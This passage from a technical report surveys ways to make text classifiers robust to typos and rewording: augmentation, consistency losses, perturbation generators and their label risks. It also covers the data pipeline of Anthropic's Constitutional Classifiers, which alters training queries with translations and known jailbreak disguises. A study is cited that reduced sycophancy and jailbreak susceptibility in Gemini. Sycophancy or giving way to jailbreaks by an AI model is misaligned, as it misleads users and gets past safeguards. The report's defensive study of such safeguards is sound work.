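5. Compute the average loss over the batch and its gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each setting.
6. Change the settings slightly in that direction, and go on to the next batch.

The developer can make the altered copies once, before training, or generate new ones each time a string comes up. Fixed copies are easier to inspect and may be the only option for slow perturbations such as machine paraphrasing. Fresh copies give more variety. If each of Hummel and colleagues' 4,459 training messages has one fixed copy, a network trains on at most 4,459 variants, however long training lasts. Generating fresh copies can raise that to 44,590 over ten passes through the data, which makes memorising them less useful.

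The perturbation rate should be chosen carefully. If each character changes with probability 1%, a fifth of 160-character messages are unchanged, and the average message has 1.6 errors. At 10%, the average is 16 errors, and about 41% of five-letter words contain at least one. Namysl and colleagues trained at 10%, assuming that a human reader can still infer the right label with up to 20% of the characters wrong. In related experiments, *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling* (2021) found that some of its error generators favoured accuracy on noisy text over accuracy on clean text, and suggests that this happened because they altered 18% to 19.5% of the tokens.

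How the program groups copies into batches can matter too. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four language models on tasks with several wordings of the instructions, then tested them on new tasks. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct answer. On the worst wording of each test task, the one-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 0.210 when trained on one wording per task and 0.363 when trained on several wordings, with only one in each batch.

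Putting all wordings of an example into the same batch worked less well. The wordings pulled 57% to 64% of the parameters in opposite directions, so their updates partly cancelled. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, however, several ways of training on many wordings lowered the worst score. Typos change a text less than rewording does, and their updates may conflict less, but Sadrieh and Štefánik did not test this.

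### Asking for equal outputs

Another way to use the copies is to require that the classifier give the same output for the original and the copy. Namysl and colleagues tried this as their second method, called stability training:

$$L(x,y) + \alpha\, D\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(\tilde{x})\big).$$

The second term is a consistency loss. For $D$ they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. In the one-word filter before augmentation, the message with "free" has a spam probability of 0.73 and its copy with "fr3e" has 0.12, so the divergence is about 1.0. It would be 0 if the two probabilities were equal. *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation* (2021) applies the same idea to whole texts, using cosine distance between the outputs.

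The consistency term does not use the label. If the classifier gives a spam message and its altered copy each a spam probability of 0.2, it is wrong about both, but the term is zero. Augmentation would penalise both errors. The consistency term would also be zero for a classifier that gave every string the same output, so training still needs the ordinary loss, which uses the labels. A developer can, however, apply the consistency term to unlabelled text, which is usually plentiful.

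Consistency training can compare a network's final outputs or its internal activations, and *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a general formula that covers both kinds of method. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried both on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the model to behave the same with and without irrelevant additions to a prompt, such as leading questions, using its own responses as targets. Both methods made the model less susceptible to such additions.

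In theory, consistency should make better use of the same copies. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, proved this for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of $d$ features. Suppose there are $N$ training examples, their targets contain random errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the perturbations disturb $d_{\text{aug}}$ of the $d$ dimensions without changing the true answer. The expected excess errors are

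$$\text{consistency: } \frac{(d-d_{\text{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{N}, \qquad \text{augmentation: } \frac{(d-d_{\text{aug}}+d')\,\sigma^2}{N},$$

where $d'$ lies between 0 and $d_{\text{aug}}$ and depends on the perturbations. With 30 features, 50 examples, a variance of 1 and 20 disturbed dimensions, consistency gives 0.2 and augmentation up to 0.6. Strict consistency removes the 20 dimensions from the problem altogether. Augmentation repeats each target, random error included, and the model can still use the disturbed dimensions to fit some of those errors.

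In experiments with text, adding a loss term that penalizes differences between a model's responses to versions of the same text has mostly not worked better than plain training on those versions. Namysl and colleagues found augmentation slightly better than stability training, which adds such a term, though they had chosen the settings of both rather arbitrarily. *Empirical Error Modeling* also reports better results with augmentation. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested one method that compares outputs and another that compares internal vectors, and neither reliably improved on plain training with several wordings. They suggest that plain training had already cut the differences between outputs two- to fivefold on tasks like those in training, leaving little for an extra term to reduce. On new tasks, most of the advantage of the extra terms disappeared. They had tuned the weight of the extra term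 only partly for one method and not at all for the other, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

Contrastive methods add a further condition, that different texts should get different vectors. Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026), in *CDAE*, left BERT unchanged and trained a small network on top of it, which compresses BERT's 768-number vector for a sentence to 128 numbers. Let $z_i$ be the compressed vector of sentence $i$ and $z_i'$ that of its altered copy, both scaled to length 1. For a batch of $B$ sentences, one half of the contrastive loss is

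$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_i'/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(z_i\cdot z_j'/T)},$$

with the constant $T$ set to 0.07. The loss is small when each sentence is closer to its own copy than to the copies of the others. The other half swaps the roles of originals and copies. A second, denoising loss requires that a decoder recover BERT's vector for the original sentence from the compressed vector of the copy. This should prevent the small network from discarding too much information.

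For training, Heydari and colleagues altered 70% of the content words by deleting them, masking them or replacing them with synonyms. They then tested how often the resulting vectors identified the original of an altered sentence among 3,000 candidates. With 90% of the content words deleted, the vectors identified the original 47% of the time, compared with about 13% for SimCSE, the best of three existing models. With synonyms, the gap was much smaller, at roughly 90% against 84%.

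The comparison favours the new network because only that network was trained on these perturbations. When a sentence loses most of its content words, its original label often no longer applies, and Heydari and colleagues acknowledge that strong perturbations may change the meaning. They did not test whether the more stable vectors improve classification.

### Copies with the wrong label

Data augmentation and consistency losses both assume that the perturbation doesn't change a text's correct label. When it does, augmentation trains the classifier on wrong labels, and a consistency loss penalizes differences in output that should be there. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (Bayer, Kaufhold and Reuter, 2021) uses the term "safety" for the probability that a perturbation keeps the correct label. For example, inserting random words into reviews is unsafe because one of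 them may be "not".

Suppose a training set has 30 unfavourable reviews containing "not worth seeing", and a program that adds typos changes "now worth seeing" to the same phrase in copies of 10 favourable reviews. If nothing else in the text helps to tell the two groups apart, the classifier that best fits these 40 examples will give a review with this phrase a 25% chance of being favourable. Without the copies, the figure would be close to zero. The classifier still predicts the right label for "not worth seeing", but with less confidence, and with more than 30 such copies it would predict the wrong one.

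More careful methods also produce some mislabelled copies. In Ravuru and Srivastava's study, one language model made the edits and another checked that they preserved the meaning. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. Bayer and colleagues point out that a developer who knows how often a type of edit preserves the label can build that rate into the training target. A copy of a favourable review would then have a target of 0.94 instead of 1. This treats all copies alike, although the errors probably cluster around a few words such as "now".

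A developer using a consistency loss can instead give it a moderate weight, so that a clear signal from the labels can override it. Yang and colleagues simulated perturbations that changed the correct answer somewhat, and found that a consistency loss with a well-chosen weight still did better than augmentation.

### How correct copies can lower clean accuracy

Training for robustness sometimes makes a classifier worse on unaltered inputs. An identity from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, helps to keep the two effects apart. In the notation used here,

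$$1-A_{\text{worst}} = (1-A_{\text{clean}}) + b,$$

where $b$ is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right as they stand but wrong in at least one allowed variant. Training on copies is meant to reduce $b$. It can raise $1-A_{\text{clean}}$ in the process and still improve worst-case accuracy overall.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that the conflict can be inherent, and proved that it is in a simple setting. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, doubted that this explains the usual experiments with images, because people easily recognise the slightly altered images, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist. Raghunathan and colleagues also found that the loss of clean accuracy shrank as the number of training images grew,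 which suggests that a shortage of data causes it.

They showed how this can happen even when every copy has the correct label. Their smallest example has three features and can be restated as a spam filter. A linear filter predicts 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, based on whether a message contains "fr3e", whether it contains a digit, and whether it contains "free". The correct weights are 1 for "fr3e", 0 for a digit and 1 for "free". The training set has one message and its altered copy.

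| Training example | "fr3e" | Digit | "free" | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Altered copy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Many sets of weights fit these examples. Raghunathan and colleagues assume that training finds the one with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient training does in a linear model whose weights start at zero. Training on the original alone gives the weights $(0, 0, 1)$. Adding the copy changes them to $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$, because splitting the weight evenly between "fr3e" and the digit gives a smaller sum of squares than $(1, 0, 1)$.

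Suppose that one ordinary message in a thousand contains "fr3e" and 40% contain a digit. Without the copy, the filter is off by 1 on the messages with "fr3e", and its average squared error on ordinary mail is 0.001. With the copy, its output is correct for those messages but off by 0.5 on nearly every message with a phone number or a time in it. The average squared error rises about a hundredfold, to about 0.10, even though the copy was correctly labelled.

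Their general formula for the clean error before augmentation minus the clean error after it is

$$v^\top \Sigma v + 2\,w^\top \Sigma v .$$

$v$ is the part of the true weights that the model learns only from the copies, $w$ is the part it has not learned, and $\Sigma$ describes how often the features occur, alone and together, in ordinary inputs. The first term is the benefit and is never negative. The second can be negative, when the effects of $v$ and $w$ tend to offset each other on ordinary inputs. In the spam example, the terms are about $0.10$ and $-0.20$, so the net effect is harmful.

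More data solves the problem here. One honest message with a digit and neither of the two words would force the digit's weight to 0 and give the correct weights $(1, 0, 1)$. Unlabelled data can also help, through a method called robust self-training. An ordinary classifier labels many unlabelled inputs, and a second classifier trains on these guesses, the labelled data and altered copies. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in linear regression without random errors, the second model is never worse than the first on clean inputs. They also tested the method on small photographs, with 500,000 unlabelled images.

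| Alteration | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Small pixel changes | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Small pixel changes | Adversarial, with self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Rotations and shifts | Ordinary | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| Rotations and shifts | Random copies | 95.1% | 67.7% |
| Rotations and shifts | Random copies, with self-training | 95.8% | 70.9% |

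Adversarial training on pixel changes lowered clean accuracy by almost eight points, and self-training recovered more than half of that loss. Training on random rotations and shifts did not lower clean accuracy. The loss evidently depends on the alteration and on how the developer chooses the copies.

Namysl and colleagues found that training on sentences with 10% random character errors preserved accuracy on the originals, which resembles the result for random rotations. But the argument that a perfect classifier must exist is weaker for text than for images, because the allowed variants may include edits that change a sentence's meaning, such as "now" to "not", and more data will not remove that conflict.

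## Ways of making altered copies

In practice, a developer supplies the distribution $P$ of perturbations as a program. Few of these programs can check whether the original label still fits the altered string, so the developer has to choose operations that preserve the label in the task at hand. Harel-Canada, Gulzar and colleagues (2022), in *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification*, point out that whether an operation preserves the label depends on the task. For example, inserting random words rarely changes the topic of a text, but it often changes the correct label when the task is to judge whether sentences are grammatical.

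### Typing, spelling and scanning errors

The simplest generators randomly replace, delete, insert or swap characters. Bayer and colleagues give examples for the word "cheese". Swapping two adjacent letters gives "cehese", shuffling the middle letters gives "ceehse", shuffling all the letters gives "eseehc", and hitting a neighbouring key gives "cheeae". The main setting is the perturbation rate. A developer can also protect some characters, and one team in Bayer and colleagues' survey left the first and last letter of every word unchanged.

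A random letter edit rarely reverses the correct label. The review "this film is now worth seeing" has 24 letters, and only one of the 600 possible single-letter substitutions turns "now" into "not". A generator that only substitutes letters from neighbouring keys cannot make this change, because "w" and "t" are three keys apart. It can still turn "good" into "food", which removes a clue to the label without suggesting the opposite one.

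People sometimes misspell a word because of how it sounds, as in "definately", and a program that imitates typing slips will never make that substitution. Developers can instead collect misspellings from real writers and use them to replace the correct words in the training text. Belinkov and Bisk used such natural errors alongside artificial ones in their work on translation. The copies are realistic, but words with no recorded misspelling stay unchanged.

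Text-recognition software makes other kinds of errors, such as reading a handwritten "dog" as "dag". The simplest generator in *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation* learns such errors from pairs of clean and scanned texts. It aligns each pair by edit distance and counts how often each token $w$ becomes $w'$ to estimate $P(w' \mid w)$. An empty token $\epsilon$ accounts for insertions and deletions. To alter "the dog barked", the program does the following.

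1. Put an empty token before, between and after the words: $\epsilon$ the $\epsilon$ dog $\epsilon$ barked $\epsilon$.
2. Replace each of the seven tokens with a random draw from its own row of the table. If "dog" came out as "dag" in 6 of 200 cases, the draw gives "dag" 3% of the time.
3. Delete any empty tokens that remain.

The draws are independent, but in real scanning one error can lead to others. In one Chinese example, the software misread a character in a sentence meaning "The tortoise meditated", and the error spread to neighbouring characters until the sentence meant "Jet black box". To imitate such errors, the same work uses a translation network trained to turn clean text into text with scanning errors. This makes the copies more realistic but also riskier, because a sentence changed as much as this one no longer supports its original label.

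### Replacing, inserting, swapping and deleting words

In *EDA*, Wei and Zou (2019) proposed four operations on whole words, which they called "easy data augmentation". The program picks one at random for each copy. Their example starts with the sentence "A sad, superior human comedy played out on the back roads of life."

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace words with synonyms | A lamentable, superior human comedy ... the backward road of life |
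| Insert a synonym of some word anywhere | ... on funniness the back roads of life |
| Swap two words | ... on roads back the of life |
| Delete words | A sad, superior human out on the roads of life |

The program takes synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary of English word meanings, and ignores context, which is how "back roads" became a "backward road". The first two operations skip words on a list of very common ones. The strength of the edits depends on a parameter $\alpha$. For a sentence of $l$ words, the program makes $n = \alpha l$ replacements, insertions or swaps, or deletes each word with probability $\alpha$. Wei and Zou recommend a smaller $\alpha$ and more copies when there is little data.

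| Training examples | $\alpha$ | Copies per example |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05 | 16 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 8 |
| 5,000 or more | 0.1 | 4 |

Wei and Zou designed EDA to raise accuracy on clean text when labelled data are scarce, and they did not measure robustness. Across five tasks and two older kinds of network, EDA raised average accuracy by 3.0 percentage points with 500 training examples and by 0.8 points with the full training sets. They expected little benefit for models such as BERT that have already trained on large amounts of text.

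Of the four operations, deletion most clearly risks making the label wrong. At $\alpha = 0.1$, it removes the "not" from "this film is not worth seeing" one time in ten. If the program picks the four operations equally often, one copy in 40 loses its "not" but keeps the label "unfavourable". Wei and Zou found that deletion severely hurt accuracy at high $\alpha$, when it removes up to half the words.

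To check the labels, they trained a network without augmentation, gave it test sentences and nine altered copies of each, and plotted its internal vectors in two dimensions. The copies landed close to their originals, but that doesn't show that their labels were right. A network insensitive to "not" would also put "worth seeing" and "not worth seeing" close together. Someone would have had to read the copies to confirm their labels.

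EDA can also return the original unchanged, for instance when a word has no synonym or a second swap undoes the first. *Probabilistic Linguistic Knowledge and Token-level Text Augmentation* (2023) describes a revised program that prevents duplicates and adds a fifth operation, which combines two to four of the others.

Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021) objected in *AEDA* that deleting words loses information, and proposed inserting only punctuation marks at random places. A copy might read "this film ; is not worth , seeing", with all the words kept in their original order. This worked better than EDA in their tests on five datasets.

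Harel-Canada and colleagues later ran both methods with BERT. The table shows clean accuracy with ten original examples per class, which each method expanded thirtyfold.

| Task | Collection | No copies | EDA | Punctuation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | AG News | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% |
| Topic | DBpedia | 95.7% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Topic | Yahoo! Answers | 56.2% | 57.9% | 59.5% |
| Opinion | Amazon | 67.3% | 59.4% | 64.7% |
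| Opinion | Yelp | 74.6% | 71.9% | 79.4% |
| Opinion | IMDB | 64.7% | 67.4% | 72.6% |

With ten examples per class, EDA raised accuracy on all three topic tasks but lowered it on two of the three opinion tasks, where a single word can decide the label. The punctuation copies beat EDA by at least five points on every opinion task. This would be expected if EDA's copies of reviews often had the wrong label, but results from so few examples are noisy, and the punctuation copies also lowered accuracy on Amazon. With 2,500 examples per class, EDA beat the punctuation copies on all three opinion tasks by less than half a point.

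### Random symbols and irregular spaces

Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, used a generator that inserts noise between words and leaves the words unchanged. They had trained RobeCzech, a Czech language model, to distinguish human writing from the output of GPT-4o. The detector classified 71.6% of essays by native Czech pupils as human, but these essays contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces but are a different character. Replacing them with ordinary spaces cut the figure to 42.4%. The training texts contained no non-breaking spaces. Al Ali et al. suspect that the model had learned to treat rare tokens in general as a sign of a human author.

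To remedy this, they scattered rare characters at random so that these characters would no longer carry any information about the author. For a text of $w$ words, the procedure is as follows.

1. Put the punctuation into a standard form with an existing program.
2. Draw a number from a normal distribution with mean $0.02w$ and spread $0.02w/5$, and round it. This is how many random "words" to add, with negative numbers counting as zero.
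3. For each new word, draw a length from a normal distribution with mean 1 and spread 1, round it in the same way, and fill the word with random printable Unicode symbols.
4. Insert the new words at random positions, which may coincide.
5. Join everything up again. Each gap is a single ordinary space with probability 0.97. Otherwise it is a run of tabs, line breaks or non-breaking spaces, whose length comes from a normal distribution with mean 1 and spread 0.2, rounded, with a minimum of 1.

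A copy of "the exam was easy" might read "the exam Ѫ was easy", with a tab before the last word. In a 500-word text, the recipe adds about ten words and makes about 15 gaps between words irregular. Roughly three of the ten added words are empty, because their lengths are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the 31% of draws below 0.5 round to zero. The noise is therefore mild, and it cannot change the correct label because a stray symbol does not affect who wrote the rest of the text.

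Al Ali and colleagues applied the noise in both training and testing. The detector then recognised 65.1% of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT as human, up from 33.8%, and its accuracy on online news rose from 86.0% to 92.7%. Its accuracy on the pupils' essays was 62.3%. The gains may not all come from the noise. In its final phase of training, the detector trained with noise also made only one pass through the data instead of three, and this alone could have made it less dependent on the style of its training texts.

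### Translation and paraphrase

Back-translation puts a sentence into another language and back, which changes its structure more than character noise or word swaps do. Wei and Zou cite a well-known 2018 example that went from English to French and back. The main setting is the intermediate language, and Tran (2026) notes in *perturber* that a more distant one makes the result drift further from the original. Back-translation handles idioms poorly. "I can't recommend this film enough" might return as "I cannot recommend this film sufficiently", which is clumsy but harmless, or as "I can't really recommend this film", which reverses the label.

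Language models can now paraphrase directly, guided by written instructions instead of numerical settings. The prompt in *Modelling and Classifying the Components of a Literature Review* (2025) asks for four rewordings that preserve the main ideas and context. Its worked example rewords "Today is a sunny day." as "The weather is bright and cloudless on this day." Another rewording in the example adds that the sunshine is in the "afternoon". This addition hardly matters for most labels, but it would for a classifier that extracts times of day. Measured by edit distance, the paper's copies differed from one another about as much as from the original, so the four were distinct paraphrases rather than one with small changes.

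When a language model writes the paraphrases, its prompt has to specify which words must not change. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) used a Mistral model to make ten paraphrases of each task instruction in a set. The model was instructed not to change class names, tags or output formats, because an instruction to answer "positive" or "negative" becomes a different task if the paraphrase asks for "good" or "bad". To check the paraphrases, the researchers gave a model either the original instruction or one random paraphrase and compared its scores on the task. Similar scores suggest that the paraphrases still work, though the average could hide errors in a few of them.

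Researchers can also choose how many copies to add to each class. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era* (2025), a comparison on emotion classification, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for several paraphrases at once, then added either as many as possible or equal numbers for every class. It also tried asking for one paraphrase at a time.

*TabAgent* (2026) calls its paraphrases label-preserving because the program always copies the label from the original. For example, a request that starts "Show events in Los Angeles" became one that starts "Please handle the following", and whatever was relevant to the first request counts as relevant to the second. Copying prevents a generator from inventing a new label, but the copied label can still be wrong if the paraphrase has dropped a detail, so "label-preserving" is a weaker claim here than earlier in this report. The program also discards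 paraphrases that duplicate a real example.

Paraphrasing by a language model cannot be used in its plain form for detectors like Al Ali and colleagues', because the label "human-written" becomes false once a model has rewritten a human essay.

### Rewriting program code

Code is easier than prose to rewrite without changing its meaning, because a program's meaning is what it does when it runs. Common rewrites rename variables, change the layout, reorder independent statements or replace one kind of loop with another. The settings determine which rewrites to use and how many to apply in sequence.

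Renaming a variable is safe only if the new name is not already in use. Replacing `i` with `k` in `for i in a: print(i)` does not affect the output. The same replacement turns `for i in a: print(i * k)` into `for k in a: print(k * k)`, which prints squares. Unlike simple search and replace, a generator that parses the code can avoid this by checking which names are in use.

Other failures are rarer and harder to see. For whole numbers, `while (i <= n)` and `while (i < n + 1)` are equivalent unless $n$ is the largest number the machine can store. In that case, computing $n + 1$ overflows, and replacing the first condition with the second adds a fault that a classifier of insecure code should report. Running the original program's tests on the copy catches many errors, but only those that occur on the inputs the tests include.

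Tran's catalogue has similar rewrites for JSON Schema, a format for specifying which fields a data record may contain. For example, they reorder the fields or add a requirement that every record already meets. This doesn't change which records are valid.

### Splitting the same string differently

BPE-dropout alters the tokens and leaves the string untouched. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the method behind GPT-2's tokenizer, starts with the smallest units and joins neighbouring pieces according to a ranked list of merges. Suppose the list contains these four:

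1. l + o → lo
2. lo + w → low
3. e + r → er
4. low + er → lower

Ordinary BPE applies all of these merges and returns "lower" as one token. BPE-dropout ignores each available merge with probability $p$ at every step, applies the highest-ranked merge that remains, and stops when none remains. With $p = 0.1$, the word stays whole 79% of the time, becomes "low" and "er" 9% of the time, and becomes "low", "e" and "r" 8% of the time. The other 4% of the time, it is split more finely. At $p = 0$ the method is ordinary BPE, and at $p = 1$ it returns single letters.

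Subword dropout changes how a string is split but not the string itself, so the label stays correct. It helps with misspelt text only indirectly. Training on "lower" split into "low" and "er" gives a network some practice in combining pieces, but does not expose it to wrong letters. Developers normally switch the dropout off after training. The method cannot help a byte-level model that never joins bytes.

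### Toolkits and checks on meaning

Most developers take generators from a library instead of writing their own. Sibyl, a tool by Harel-Canada and colleagues, has 41 operations, some of which change the label on purpose. Tran lists several older libraries, including NLPAug, AugLy and TextAttack. He objects that each study tends to write its own version of an edit, so "typos" may not mean the same edit in one paper as in another.

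Tran's own tool, perturber, is an open-source service from IBM with 68 perturbations in 11 families. A user sends a text, the name of one perturbation, its settings and a random seed, and receives the altered text. The same request gives the same result unless the perturbation calls a language model. To combine perturbations, the user feeds the output of one into the next. Tran built the service to test language models, but a developer could also use it to make altered copies for training.

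Several of the listed methods alter text more carefully than EDA. One deletes common words but keeps negations, question words and logical words, so it doesn't remove the "not" from a review. Another replaces words with synonyms and tries to identify which sense of a word fits the context. A third generates realistic typos by mixing keyboard slips with phonetic misspellings, doubled letters and missing spaces.

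Tran also measured whether the perturbations preserve meaning. He used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to judge 313 pairs of original and altered texts, and edit distance to confirm that the texts had changed. The model judged the meaning to be the same in every pair that differed in layout, in equivalent forms such as curly and straight quotation marks, or in padding at the ends. It did so for 74% of pairs with word-level edits, and for 67% of pairs across all the perturbations that Tran considers natural, compared with 15% for a control group of perturbations that change the content. Tran also found and corrected two faults in the tool through this test.

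All the pairs came from six original texts, so the rates are only a rough indication. The judge's verdicts also need some care, because it accepted a rewrite that changed "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France". Look-alike characters and other character edits scored low. Tran expected this because they change the surface heavily, although a reader can still recover the text. He is probably right about readers, but if so, the judge is not measuring what readers understand, and its high scores deserve some doubt too.

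### The training data of a deployed filter

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with the company's Claude models and block content such as help with chemical weapons. Language models generate most of the classifiers' training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the pipeline but omits some details for security reasons.

1. People write a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. In an example from Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a company blog post, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals.
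2. A language model writes queries for every category, and both harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Another model removes cases in which the first one refused to write what the developers had asked for.
4. A program alters the queries and answers. It translates them into other languages, has a language model paraphrase them, varies the standing instructions at the start of a conversation and adds known disguises. It also chains these operations together.
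5. The developers add harmless queries that outside contractors collected.

The fourth step translates copies without translating them back, so a copy in French stays in French. This trains the filter to recognise the same request in another language, which back-translation could not do.

Sharma and colleagues trained filters with different numbers of alterations, using a quarter of the usual data. Filters trained with more kinds of alteration generally caught more harmful material at the same rate of false alarms. Adding examples of permitted content written from the constitution improved robustness by over 40%. But for one filter they left out queries from an automated attack generator, because its supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the forbidden categories, which made the labels unreliable. If such an example goes into the fourth step, all its translations and paraphrases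 get the same doubtful label.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) used the same method to make data for the successor system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. For one component, they replaced the yes-or-no labels with probabilities from another classifier and got about the same results. This mildly supports the original labels, but the other classifier had learned from data of this kind and may share their errors. The researchers suggest that examples closer to real user traffic could improve the filters.

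For *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a multilingual filter that anyone can download, the developers set the rules before generating any examples. Each rule names a harmful behaviour and related legitimate contexts, such as journalism or support for victims, so that the generator can write both harmful and legitimate examples. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) reports a dataset of a million queries, half safe and half unsafe. Of these, 200,000 are paraphrases, and a language model wrote the rest from scratch.

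### Cost, coverage and the risk of wrong labels

Simple edits take almost no computing time. Tran's perturbations that need no language model took a median of 24 microseconds per call on his machine, so one processor could make a million copies in about half a minute. Each paraphrase needs a model call, and checking it needs more calls. The ratings below are approximate, and those in the last column depend on the task.

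| Family | Cost per copy | Forms covered | Risk of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters and neighbouring keys | Very low | Typos | Low, but higher in short texts |
| Misspellings from real writers | Low, once someone has collected them | Recorded misspellings only | Low |
| Learned scanning errors | Low, but needs paired clean and scanned text | Errors of the software that produced the scans | Low for single words, higher for whole phrases |
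| EDA | Very low | Small changes of wording and order | Moderate for topics, high for opinions |
| Random punctuation, symbols and spaces | Very low | Stray characters and irregular spacing | Very low |
| Back-translation | Two runs of a translation model | Wording and sentence structure | Moderate, higher with distant languages |
| Language-model paraphrase | At least one model call, plus checks | Wording, structure and style | Moderate, very high if the label is "human-written" |
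| Program rewrites | Low, but needs a parser | Names, layout and equivalent structures | Very low with name checks and tests |
| BPE-dropout | Almost nothing | New splits of the same string | None |

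## How much augmentation helps against random variation

Augmentation is most likely to help when the same kind of program generates the training copies and the test variants, and the test variants are not selected to make the classifier fail. Training then optimizes nearly the same thing the test measures, accuracy under random variation. Even so, the gains range from very large to none, and they depend a good deal on how badly the classifier did without augmentation.

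### A phishing filter trained on noisy email

In *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection*, Sajad U P (2025) fine-tuned DistilBERT on about 18,650 emails, 39% of them phishing. For one version of the phishing filter, a program picked 30% of the training emails and corrupted about 10% of the characters in each. It inserted, deleted and substituted characters at random, with a preference for look-alikes such as "0" for "o". A similar program corrupted the test emails at three rates, and every version of the filter was tested on the same corrupted emails.

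| Training | Clean | 5% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.0% | 94.3% | 84.2% | 54.5% |
| Character noise | 97.9% | 97.0% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Shifted vectors | 98.0% | 95.8% | 87.8% | 60.5% |
| Both methods | 98.1% | 97.3% | 97.0% | 93.2% |

At 10% noise, augmentation cut the share of misclassified emails from 15.8% to 3.6%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. At 20% noise, about two thirds of five-letter words contain an error. The ordinary filter then scored below the roughly 61% that a program would get by labeling every email legitimate. The augmented filter still scored 91.6%, although it was trained on copies with only half as much noise. The form of adversarial training in the third row, which shifts the token vectors in the direction that raises the error, helped much less than character noise.

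Sajad U P repeated the test on 39,154 emails from a collection that is mostly spam. With 20% noise, the ordinary filter fell from 99.4% to 67.6%, while the filter trained with both methods fell only to 95.7%. Sajad U P seems to have trained new filters on this second collection, so the test repeats the first result and shows little about how the filters handle unfamiliar mail, although the study presents it as a test across domains. All the runs used a single random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point are not meaningful.

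These are about the best results for augmentation in the literature covered here. Emails may be an easy case, since a long message has many clues, and a filter that recognises half of the damaged words can probably classify the message without the rest.

### How fast performance falls as noise rises

Tao and colleagues measured how much noise harms larger models, using nine that produce sentence embeddings. These models turn a sentence into a vector so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The main score was the rank correlation $\rho$ between the similarity of two sentences' vectors and people's ratings of how similar the sentences are. The tests covered 13 noise rates $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.5, either dropping that share of the words or replacing that share of the characters with random ones. Other tests imitated neighbouring-key typos and typical scanning errors.

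They fitted each model's results with the curve

$$\frac{\rho(\varepsilon)}{\rho(0)} = A e^{-k\varepsilon} + (1-A),$$

where $k$ is the decay rate and $1-A$ is the part of the score that noise never removes. For all nine models $A$ was about 1, so $k$ alone describes the fall.

| | Words dropped | Characters replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate $k$ | 1.41 to 1.57 | 5.68 to 8.70 |
| Share of clean score kept at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 87–89% | 51–63% |
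| Spread between models | 2.2% | 14.2% |

The spread is the standard deviation across models divided by their mean, averaged over the noise levels. A model loses half its score when 46% of the words are missing if $k = 1.5$, and when 10% of the characters are wrong if $k = 7$. The curve summarizes the effect of character noise only roughly. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $k = 8.70$ would mean that a model keeps 42% of its score, but the lowest measured figure was 51%.

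Missing words affect the nine models almost identically, so a developer can predict the loss from the clean score, but predicting the loss from wrong characters requires testing the particular model. The uniformity for missing words comes from training. Tao and colleagues gave eight other networks the same short contrastive training, and their decay rates for dropped words went from between 2.1 and 9.7 to between 1.41 and 1.57. Under character noise, the same training only reduced the networks' spread from 29.7% to 13.0%.

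The remaining differences under character noise seem to come largely from the tokenizer. Wrong characters disturbed 4 to 10 times as many tokens as missing words, partly because changing one character in ten damages about 41% of five-letter words, while dropping one word in ten removes 10% of them. The gap per edit is smaller, since one changed character disturbed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and one dropped word disturbed 1.0 to 1.7.

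Two further experiments support the explanation. The first kept the number of wrong characters the same but grouped them into longer blocks, which damaged fewer words. Going from single characters to blocks of 12 cut the disturbance from 0.73 to 0.36 edits per token, and the spread between the nine models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. The second was the comparison in which the character-level model CANINE withstood wrong characters better than three subword models. With dropped words, all four models kept 85% to 90% of their scores, so CANINE was not simply more robust in general.

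The number of disturbed tokens only partly explains how far the sentence vector moves. For the same number of disturbed tokens, dropping a word moved the vector about three times as far as changing characters did. This makes sense because a misspelt word still keeps some of its meaning.

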